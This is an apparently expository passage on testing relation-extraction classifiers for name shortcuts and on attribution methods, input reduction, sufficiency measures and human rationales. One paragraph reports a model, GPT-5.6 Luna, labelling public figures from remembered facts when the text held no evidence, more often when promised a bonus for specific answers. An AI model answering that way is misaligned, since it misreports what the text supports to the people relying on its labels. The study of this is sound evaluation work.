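A more direct test changes the names in the test sentences without retraining the classifier. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) states the underlying principle that if the text contains enough evidence for the label, the prediction should stay the same whichever entity the text mentions. The test is fair only if replacing the names doesn't change the correct label.

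Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, developed ENTRE, a method that replaces the names of people and organisations with others of the same type, drawn at random from 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations in Wikipedia. They first cleaned TACRED's test set, because more than 10% of the sentences had a wrongly marked entity (in one, Bank of America was marked as a person). This left 12,419 of the 15,509 sentences.

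The F1 score of LUKE, a pretrained model designed to represent entities as well as words, fell from 72.7 to 45.0, a relative loss of 38%, although the paper reports 44%. The score of IRE, another strong classifier, fell from 74.6 to 49.3, a relative loss of 34%.

These scores are close to a worst case. Whenever the classifier still gives the right answer, ENTRE draws new names and tries again, up to 200 times. Suppose a classifier is right about a sentence for 99% of all possible replacements. If the draws are independent, its chance of being right on all 200 is

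$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

So the drop shows that names which change the model's prediction are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary new name would change it. Some of the names ENTRE finds also suggest a relation themselves. When "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter" replaced two entities in a sentence about a government loan, LUKE predicted the relation "members".

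In most of the examples Wang and colleagues print, the label is still correct after the names are replaced, though sometimes with less evidence for it. In one sentence, ENTRE renamed a mother and daughter, both called Kercher, as Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen. The sentence still identifies one as the other's mother, but it has lost the shared surname, a reasonable clue to kinship.

Wang and colleagues also trained IRE with types in place of names. This version scored 60.9 on the original TACRED test set and 61.3 after the names were replaced. It therefore did better than the ordinary version on the new names but almost 14 points worse on the original ones. Peng and colleagues found a much smaller drop for BERT, so types replace names better in some classifiers than in others.

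They also report that names act as shortcuts in more than 70% of instances, meaning that LUKE gives the right label from the names alone. This figure is less informative because 79.5% of TACRED's sentences are labelled "no relation". If the count includes those, a classifier that always gave that label would do at least as well.

Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, did not search for names that caused errors. They chose replacements at random by four rules, which they illustrate with "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa":

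- A same-role replacement fills the same position in another sentence with the same relation, such as Michelangelo for Leonardo.
- A same-type replacement comes from a sentence with a different relation, such as Barack Obama.
- A different-type replacement is another kind of thing, such as the company Stratolaunch.
- Masking puts a special token where the name was.

Applying each rule to the subject alone, the object alone, and both together gave 12 test sets built from 6,277 TACRED sentences. The table shows F1 when both arguments changed. The average covers six systems, one of them in two versions.

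| Arguments | LUKE | SpanBERT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0 | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| Same role | 64.9 | 39.8 | 48.1 |
| Same type | 57.3 | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| Different type | 31.7 | 22.9 | 16.0 |
| Masked | 27.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

Across all 12 sets, average F1 fell from 68.0 to 35.0, a relative loss of 48.5%. That average includes sentences with implausible replacements, such as a company as a painter, and sentences with no names. On the six sets that used same-role or same-type replacements, mean F1 was about 47.9, a relative loss of about 30%. This smaller loss is a better estimate of how much the systems depended on particular names, but it is still approximate because the original scores appear to come from the full test set and the scores on modified sentences from only part of it.

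Replacing an entity with one of a different type can also change the correct label. If a city replaces "Italy" in "He lives in Italy", the relation changes from country of residence to city of residence. Nolano and colleagues checked for this in the relations most at risk. Between about 1% and 7% of the new sentences expressed a similar relation instead of the original one, which is too few to explain the drop.

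Masking has a different problem because a classifier may never have seen the mask in training. BERT scored 57.0 in Peng and colleagues' context-only test. LUKE is otherwise the stronger classifier, but it scored 27.7 when Nolano and colleagues masked both names. Much of LUKE's drop in score may come from the unfamiliar input. One system that allows only certain entity types for each relation scored zero on masked sentences, presumably because a mask has no type.

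The systems mostly answered "no relation", the most common label in training, when given odd inputs. Nolano and colleagues attribute the errors to reliance on names, but acknowledge that the systems might react the same way to any unexpected change. They suggest replacing or masking other words, such as verbs, to test this. A related experiment on another dataset, ACE 05, keeps the arguments and changes the context.

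### Large language models and remembered facts

Most of the systems tested between 2020 and 2024 had been fine-tuned on the dataset being studied. A large language model that classifies from instructions alone has no such training set from which to learn to associate Bank of America with "no relation". But it contains far more information about the entities, so the main concern is that it may rely on those stored facts instead of the text.

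The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes disagreement in earlier research about whether models follow their memory or the text when the two conflict. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models followed a single conflicting text at least 94% of the time. The paper also notes that clumsy entity substitutions can signal that a text is implausible, whereas fluent texts do not. Some older results may therefore partly reflect how researchers changed the names. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts had little effect on tasks that need little outside knowledge, which should include classifying a relation that the sentence states clearly.

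Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, tested relation classification with five small open models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, the models chose among the correct relation, its inverse (such as "father" for "child") and an unrelated one. On sentences from the FewRel dataset, without descriptions of the relations, the mean score was 42.5 with the original names, 39.6 with invented names and 37.7 with masked names. On the TekGen dataset, the means were 55.2, 55.0 and 52.8, and none of the differences was significant at the 5% level.

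These losses are much smaller than those in the TACRED tests, but the two are only roughly comparable. Several models had F1 scores below 3% on FewRel, far worse than picking one of three options at random, so something other than the names was causing errors. Individual results also varied widely. With descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 69.6 to 14.4 in one direction with invented names, but was 53.4 with masks. If the drop came only from losing the familiar names, masks should have lowered the score at least as much.

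Efeoglu and Paschke say their results are not direct evidence of memorization. They did not check how many names their software had failed to replace, or whether it had given a father a woman's name. *MemoReason* (2026) deals with such mismatches by recording attributes like age, nationality and gendered forms, which have to stay consistent when a person in a document is replaced. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing names altogether can make a question unanswerable.

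The clearest evidence about recent commercial models comes from a related task. Wang and Song asked three of them to label people's occupation, age, country of residence and gender from short texts, using only what the text stated or clearly implied. Each text described an invented person who had either the name of one of 995 public figures or a matched control name. When a text contradicted the facts about the public figure, for example by describing a plumber in Winnipeg, none of the models gave the public figure's label under the standard instructions.

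The results changed when the text did not give the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment, given only that she likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. Across such texts, it gave the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for public figures than for invented names, and the remembered country 6.8 points more often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no such effect for occupation, age or country. Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied for public figures in these three categories, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have missed the problem.

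A test that only sets names against clear evidence in the sentence would also have missed this shortcut, because all three of these models did well when that evidence was present. ENTRE and most of Nolano and colleagues' replacements leave the evidence in place. Finding the shortcut requires a test that removes the evidence and keeps the names.

The option to decline to answer also matters. Wang and Song let their models choose "cannot determine", an option that Klöser and colleagues' relation classifier lacks. When Wang and Song's instructions included a promised bonus for every specific answer, the occupation effect in GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 17.0 to 29.3 points.

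## Finding the text that fixes a model's decision

Replacing or removing names tests a suspicion that someone already has, but other methods can be used without one. They take a trained classifier, a text and the predicted label, and return a span, a set of tokens (not necessarily adjacent) that supposedly determined the label. Some methods estimate each token's influence on the prediction, called its attribution score, and keep the highest-scoring tokens. Others remove tokens and check whether the label stays the same.

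### Scoring each token

The most direct way to score a token is to remove it and measure how much the label's probability drops. This is called the leave-one-out score. If a classifier gives the label "family" a probability of 0.95 for a whole text and 0.60 for the text without "wife", the score of "wife" is 0.35. Scoring every token takes one extra run of the classifier per token.

Gradients give a cheaper estimate. A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding $e_i$. The gradient $\partial f/\partial e_i$ describes how fast the label's score $f$ changes as each of those numbers changes. Gradient-times-input multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

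$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_i}$$

If a token's embedding is (2, −1) and its gradient is (0.3, 0.1), its score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. One backward pass through the network scores all the tokens. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) reports that this gradient-based estimate selected the same words for removal as leaving out each word in turn.

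The estimate assumes that the slope at the actual text stays the same further away. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a counterexample, a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient-times-input assigns $x$ a score of zero, even though the whole rise is due to $x$.

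Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a neutral input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is one number in an embedding, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers. For the one-variable function with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the correct total. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points, and up to 1,000 for a translation system.

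For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline in which every embedding is zero, while acknowledging that no real text produces such an input. In one of its examples, a classifier had to recognise what kind of answer a question calls for. Integrated gradients showed that the name "charles", in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, counted towards "yes or no", which looks very much like a shortcut based on the name.

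LIME and SHAP need only the classifier's outputs. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A token's exact Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the tokens one at a time to the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, obtains the same values from a LIME-style regression with particular weights if the regression covers every possible combination of missing tokens. In practice, it uses a sample of these combinations.

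Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the label's score and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer. Under the basic rule, a neuron's relevance goes to the neurons below it in proportion to what each of them contributed. If $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above, the relevance of neuron $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j R_j \cdot \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_k q_{kj}}$$

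If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. For transformers such as BERT, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version that multiplies the input by a gradient computed with modified rules. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the other main component of each layer.

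Researchers also disagree about whether LRP scores depend on details of a network that don't affect its output. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input but receive different LRP scores. But Sarpong and Commey list LRP's standard rules as giving equal scores to equivalent networks. The counterexample is the stronger evidence, at least for the version of LRP that Sundararajan and colleagues tested.

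Attention weights are the cheapest scores, because the network computes them anyway. In a simple attention layer, each token has an internal representation $h_i$, and the network computes

$$u_i = \tanh(Wh_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^\top c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^\top c)}$$

where $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one and determine how much each representation contributes to the next step. By then, however, the representation of "wife" may already contain information from "coworkers", so a high weight on "wife" need not mean that the word itself mattered. Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *From outputs to insights*, cite several studies in which attention weights often did not correlate with other importance scores.

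The table compares the cost of scoring a text of 30 tokens.

| Method | Access needed | Computation beyond the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Attention layers | Almost none |
| Gradient-times-input | Gradients | 1 backward pass |
| LRP | Every layer | 1 backward pass with modified rules |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Leave-one-out | Outputs | 30 runs |
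| LIME, KernelSHAP | Outputs | 1 run per sampled copy |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | About 1.07 billion runs ($2^{30}$) |

These methods can disagree even when none of them is in error. Suppose a score is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, since only $x_1$ limits the score along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half the credit, since neither can raise the score alone. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

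### Turning scores into a span

Someone still has to decide where to cut the ranking. Suppose a method gives these scores to "the wife of one of my friends": "wife" 0.50, "one" 0.15, the first "of" 0.12, "friends" 0.08, "my" 0.03, and 0.01 each for "the" and the second "of". Keeping the top three tokens gives "wife of one", which is what a person needs to see. Keeping the top two gives only the arguments, "wife" and "one". A threshold of 0.2 leaves only "wife", as does keeping the top tokens until they account for half of the total score. Depending on the cutoff, the same scores can therefore suggest that the model uses the words a person needs or that it relies on a shortcut.

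The order of tokens also depends on whether they are ranked by signed score or absolute value. Tokens with negative scores count against the label. Ranking by signed score puts them last, while ranking by absolute value may put them first.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, sets the number of tokens in the model's span to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. This is convenient for measuring overlap but a poor choice for finding shortcuts, because if people mark eight words on average, the model's span will also have eight, even if two were enough to fix its label.

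Another option is to add tokens in order of their scores until the classifier gives its original label from those tokens alone. The span's length then depends on the model, but finding it requires a few extra runs.

A developer can also build text selection into the classifier. Mendez Guzman and colleagues describe systems in which one component selects words and a second predicts the label from only those words, so the selected span necessarily contains everything the second component read. However, this requires building a new classifier, so it can't explain how an existing one works. The first component also reads the whole text, so its choice of words may itself give away the label.

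### Input reduction

Input reduction skips the question of where to cut by removing the least important words for as long as the label holds. In the basic version, Feng and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and record its label.
2. Score each remaining word for that label with gradient-times-input.
3. Remove the word with the lowest score and run the classifier again.
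4. If the label is unchanged, return to step 2. Otherwise, restore the last word and stop.

Recomputing the scores matters because removing a single word can change them sharply. In one question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was removed.

Always removing the least important word may miss a shorter result, so the researchers added beam search, which follows several shortened versions at once. At each step, it can remove any of the $k$ least important words, where $k = \max(1, \min(5, L-3))$ and $L$ is the number of words remaining. The basic version takes about one forward and one backward pass per removed word, and beam search multiplies that computation.

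They tested three systems, all built on recurrent networks, an older design than BERT's. One searched a paragraph for the answer to a question (the SQuAD dataset), one classified SNLI's sentence pairs, and one answered questions about pictures (VQA). They shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or picture whole.

The reduced texts averaged 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", yet the system still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

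Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the system had answered correctly and showed the original versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. They also fine-tuned each system to be less certain about reduced texts. Alongside the usual training objective, they maximised the entropy of the predicted probabilities on these texts, which is highest when all labels are equally likely:

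$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\left(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\right)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced text, $H$ is entropy and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second goal. The table shows people's accuracy in percent (F1 score for SQuAD) on the original texts and on the reduced texts from before and after this training.

| Task | Original | Reduced, before | Reduced, after |
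|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

In SNLI, the remaining word and the premise still gave people some information about the label, so Feng and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the reduced texts lack the information to support any label. If workers had guessed without using the text, their accuracies on the three labels would add up to about 100%, whatever label they preferred. The accuracies added up to 141% on the reduced texts and 208% on the original texts.

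The systems' accuracy hardly changed after entropy training, and the reduced texts grew to 5.0 words for SQuAD, 2.2 for SNLI and 2.9 for VQA. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?". Human accuracy fell slightly for neutral SNLI pairs and rose only a little for the other SNLI labels, although the paper describes it as rising on all three tasks. Some of the improvement could come from having more words to read. To check this, the researchers had workers choose between each reduced text and a text of the same length made by deleting words at random. Before the training, workers chose each about equally often on SQuAD and SNLI. Afterwards, they preferred the reduced text 63% of the time on SQuAD and between 51% and 59% on SNLI, but on VQA the preference stayed at about 62%.

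Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence, since ordinary training does not train models to give low-confidence predictions on fragments. Shortcuts may also contribute. When they gave 150 reduced SNLI texts to a second model with a different architecture, it predicted the same label for 81.3% of them. This agreement would be surprising if each fragment exploited only a quirk of the first model. Annotation artifacts in SNLI are a natural explanation.

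### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, also remove tokens but require more than an unchanged label. They choose a threshold $\tau$, such as a probability of 0.9, and look for a smallest set of tokens $S$ for which

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau$$

where $x_S$ is the text with every token outside $S$ masked. Each masked token gets the average embedding, which affected predictions less than an embedding of zeros did. The result is a sufficient input subset.

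Checking every possible set of tokens would take too long, so Carter and colleagues search backward. At each step, the program tries masking each remaining token, then masks the one that lowers $f$ the least, until every token is masked. It then restores tokens in reverse order until $f$ reaches the threshold. For 30 tokens, this takes 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 model runs. The search continues past the first failure, where input reduction would stop, because $f$ sometimes falls below the threshold and recovers as more tokens are masked. Removing any single token from the final set would bring $f$ below the threshold, but a different, smaller set that reaches it may exist.

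The researchers also tested spans from integrated gradients and LIME on a network that predicted aroma ratings from beer reviews. When these spans had as many words as the sufficient subset, the network's output on them was often far below the threshold. Extending the spans until the output reached the threshold made them much longer and added many more unimportant words. High-scoring words are not always enough to produce the label, perhaps because the methods score each word separately while the network combines them.

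Sufficient subsets can reveal a shortcut when two classifiers perform similarly. For the beer reviews, a convolutional network often needed only general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice" to predict a good aroma. A recurrent network more often needed combinations like "complex aroma". The convolutional network had apparently learned that people who like a beer tend to like its smell.

The method returns nothing if the classifier reaches the threshold with every token masked. This matters in relation classification, where a classifier may predict "no relation" by default. A classifier scores some label highest even for an empty text, and that prediction can't be attributed to any span.

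Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They tested classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. With 95% of the pixels in each picture masked, the classifiers were as accurate as on full pictures and slightly more confident on average, even though the remaining pixels looked meaningless to people.

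They then trained new classifiers on only those pixels and lost little accuracy, which they take as evidence that the pixels contain real patterns in the dataset. But the search chose pixels that supported the first classifier's prediction, so the selection itself could have revealed that prediction to the new classifiers. The pixel subsets also transferred poorly between networks. A network classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8% on them. The SNLI fragments transferred much better between systems, so they are stronger evidence of shared patterns in the dataset.

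### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Whichever method produced a span, two measures from DeYoung and colleagues test how much it matters to the classifier. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for text $x$, and let $r$ be the span. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the span. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for the full text, 0.40 without the span and 0.90 for the span alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, so removing the span makes a large difference. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so the span does almost as well as the full text. Despite its name, a lower sufficiency value is better. It can even be negative if the classifier is more confident about the span alone.

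A decision region should have a low sufficiency value. It also has to be short, because selecting the whole text would give a sufficiency of exactly zero. Klöser and colleagues keep the region short by starting from the two arguments and adding words.

DeYoung and colleagues compared three scoring methods and random scores on a classifier that combined BERT with a recurrent network. They averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid relying on one cut-off. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

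| Scores | Film reviews | FEVER (checking claims) | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME did best on both measures in all three datasets. It had an advantage because it computes its scores by running the classifier on texts with words removed, as the measures also do. Attention was barely better than random on FEVER, and on e-SNLI (SNLI with human rationales) its spans were worse than random ones at preserving the prediction. The e-SNLI figures need some caution because the texts average 16 tokens, and 5% of that is less than one token.

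Comprehensiveness can also be misleading when a text has several sufficient spans. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The room was wonderful and the staff were superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. With "wonderful" alone, the probability is 0.90. Removing "wonderful" lowers it only to 0.93, because "superb" is still there. "Wonderful" therefore has a good sufficiency of 0.05 but a comprehensiveness of only 0.02. Leave-one-out would score both adjectives near zero, although removing both might cut the probability to 0.40.

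Carter and colleagues' search finds multiple sufficient subsets by masking the first one and repeating the search on the remaining tokens until they no longer reach the threshold. In one beer review, it found three separate subsets that were each enough for the model to predict a good aroma. The search returns two words as one subset if the decision needs both, and as two subsets if either is enough.

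Comparing a model's decisions with people's is complicated because more than one span may lead the model to the same label. In "Anna and her husband Tom celebrated their wedding anniversary", a person might mark "her husband" as the evidence for a family relation, while a search returns "their wedding anniversary" for the model. The two spans do not overlap, yet the model might give the same label if it were shown only "her husband".

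## Human rationales and their overlap with model spans

A human rationale is the set of words a person marks as grounds for a label. It varies with the question, the annotator and the label, though comparisons with models often treat it as a fixed standard. For example, whether a person marks only "her husband" or also "their wedding anniversary" depends a good deal on the instructions.

### How people mark a rationale

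For most rationale datasets, annotators read the whole text, choose a label and highlight the words that support it. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which highlighting at most doubled the time needed for tasks such as sentiment classification.

The rules for highlighting can affect the measured overlap. DeYoung and colleagues report that e-SNLI annotators had to mark at least one word of the premise for entailment, and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could mark only words in the hypothesis. But nobody can tell that a hypothesis is neutral without reading the premise, so the spans from a classifier that used both sentences properly would differ from the human rationale.

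Annotators who highlight words have already read the whole text, and sometimes they also know the label. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) gave people short biographies with the subject's occupation and asked which words supported it. They warn that such rationales show how people justify a decision, which may differ from how they reach one. Annotators who have read the full sentence may also find it hard to say which words they could have done without. Klöser and colleagues avoid this problem by revealing the text step by step, so annotators can choose a label before seeing the rest.

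### Enough words or all of them

Some annotation instructions ask for enough words to support the label, while others ask for every relevant word. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that very few projects explicitly ask for every word. They also cite a legal dataset in which some groups of annotators used "holistic reasoning" and others used "bare-minimum reasoning".

Human rationales can cover much more of a text when annotators are asked to mark all the evidence. In ERASER's validation set of film reviews, the original rationales covered 7.5% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues asked new annotators to mark all the evidence in 50 other reviews, the share was 19.1%. For articles about clinical trials, it rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. The annotators and texts also differed, so these figures give only a rough estimate of the instruction's effect.

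When annotators mark all the evidence in a text, a model gets credit even if it used a valid clue other than the annotator's first choice. But a model that needed only one of three valid clues then appears to have missed the other two.

Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023), in *Did the Models Understand Documents?*, used a stricter procedure to collect all the evidence. They worked with DocRED, a dataset of Wikipedia texts in which a relation may depend on several sentences. After one annotator marked the evidence for a relation, the next tried to infer the relation with those words masked, which is a human version of the comprehensiveness test. If the second annotator could still infer it, they marked more words, and the checks continued until nobody added any. The annotators marked 27,732 evidence words for 7,342 relations in 699 documents, or about 3.8 words per relation.

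The wording of the question affects which words annotators mark. Eberle and colleagues asked some annotators why a person was described as, say, a surgeon, and others why the person was described as a surgeon rather than a physician. Both groups had to mark all the relevant words, but the first group marked eight on average and the second marked four. In one surgeon's biography, only the first group marked "medical degree", presumably because physicians have medical degrees too. A classifier always chooses among a fixed set of labels, so the second question is arguably closer to its task.

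### Agreement between annotators

Raw agreement between two annotators is misleading because most words in a text are irrelevant and both will leave them unmarked. Two people who each mark a quarter of the words at random will agree on 62.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is zero for the two random markers and one for perfect agreement.

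DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for six of their datasets and describe the agreement as high. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude from a wider range of studies that agreement on rationales is often low, though usually better than chance. Part of the difference may come from how researchers calculate agreement. For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote of all three, which includes that annotator's own vote. Three people who each marked a quarter of the words at random would score about 0.43 by this method. The reported value of 0.74 is well above that, but it overstates how much two annotators agree.

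Agreement also varies by label. When Eberle and colleagues compared the rationales from their two questions, kappa for the five occupations ranged from 0.40 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists. Every dentist's biography contained an obvious word such as "dental", and the annotators always marked it. Only half of the physicians' biographies contained "medical" or "medicine", and annotators marked those words in 60 to 70% of such cases. A kappa of 0.4 between a model and a person would therefore be poor for dentists but about as good as anyone could expect for physicians.

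### When a human rationale is not enough for a model

A rationale that seems sufficient to people may not be sufficient for a model. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this on six datasets with logistic regression, a random forest, a recurrent network and RoBERTa. They measured how sufficient the marked words were for each classifier, but reversed DeYoung and colleagues' scale, so 1 means that the label's probability does not fall when the classifier is given only those words.

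RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier, but human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or the random forest in five of the six datasets. On e-SNLI, the rationales' sufficiency for RoBERTa was 0.77, and its accuracy dropped significantly when its input contained only the marked words. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, sufficiency was 0.85 but accuracy rose, because a classifier can be less confident and still be right more often.

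Some of these failures come from the annotators. For the FEVER claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the rationale omitted the album's title, and the sufficiency was 0.005. In other cases, the rationale seems sound. For the premise that a man "sits" on a couch and the hypothesis that he is "laying" down, the annotators marked those two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the sufficiency was 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the classifier not learning the expected rule, although it had also never trained on two-word fragments.

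To separate the effect of missing information from that of unfamiliar input, they retrained RoBERTa on marked words alone. This improved its accuracy on inputs containing only those words in four of the six datasets, and the gain was significant for e-SNLI. But the e-SNLI result is hard to interpret because the highlighting rules reveal part of the label. If the premise contains no marked words, the label must be neutral. A classifier trained on these rationales could learn that rule, which would be a new shortcut created by the annotation.

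A high sufficiency can be just as misleading. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, annotators marked nothing in "makes sense. have a good one", since it contains no attack. The classifier predicted "no attack" for an empty text anyway, so this empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971. Carton and colleagues correct for this with the sufficiency of an empty text, $s_0$:

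$$s_{\text{norm}} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

The polite comment then scores zero, because its rationale told the classifier nothing new.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a person marks the set of words $H$ and a method returns the set $M$ for the model. The usual scores are

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}, \quad \text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|M|}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H|}$$

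$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|H \cap M|}{|H| + |M|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words in both the human rationale and the model's span, divided by the number in at least one of them. Precision is the share of the span's words that are also in the rationale, recall is the share of the rationale's words that are also in the span, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

In "He worked at NBC Entertainment", the arguments are "He" and "NBC Entertainment", and the relation is employment. A person's span contains all five words. Suppose the model gives its final label from "He", "NBC" and "Entertainment" alone.

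| Words counted | IoU | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Without the arguments | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The model's span in the first row lacks both of the words that state the relation, although its scores look respectable. All the overlap comes from the arguments, which every span in relation classification includes by definition. Longer names would raise the score. In "He worked at the National Broadcasting Company", a model that used only the arguments would have an IoU of 5/7, or 0.71, without using any more of the context. The perfect precision is also uninformative because the person marked the whole sentence, so any span would score 1.0.

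Common ways of processing these scores can hide the problem completely. DeYoung and colleagues count a predicted span as a match if its IoU with a human span is above 0.5, so this span would count as a match. Eberle and colleagues keep as many of the model's top-scoring words as the person marked, which would be five here, and the agreement would be perfect.

Average precision avoids choosing a cutoff. It takes the model's full ranking of words and rewards human-marked words near the top:

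$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(i)\,\mathbf{1}(i)$$

where $n$ is the number of words in the text, $P(i)$ is the precision among the top $i$ words, and $\mathbf{1}(i)$ is 1 if the person marked the word ranked $i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the ranking is "NBC", "Entertainment", "He", "worked", "at". Average precision is 1.0 if all five words count as human evidence, as it would be for any ranking. If only "worked" and "at" count, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 0.325, the lowest score that any ranking of this sentence could get.

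DeYoung and colleagues use a closely related measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. Attention came closest to the human rationales in five of the seven datasets, out of the three scoring methods they compared. On film reviews, attention scored 0.417, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. LIME did best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency for these reviews, so choosing the method that agreed best with people would have meant rejecting it.

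### Sorting cases by type of overlap

A single average also mixes very different cases. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) sorts individual examples by IoU, precision, recall and whether the model was right. It reports eight recurring patterns in tests on images and beer reviews.

| Relation between the spans | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | Human aligned | Confuser |
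| Model's span lies inside the human span | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Model's span includes the human span and more | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Little or no overlap | Sufficient context | Distractor |

One image classifier recognised an electric locomotive from the train tracks around it, which were outside the area that people had marked. This is called "sufficient context" and is a likely sign of a shortcut.

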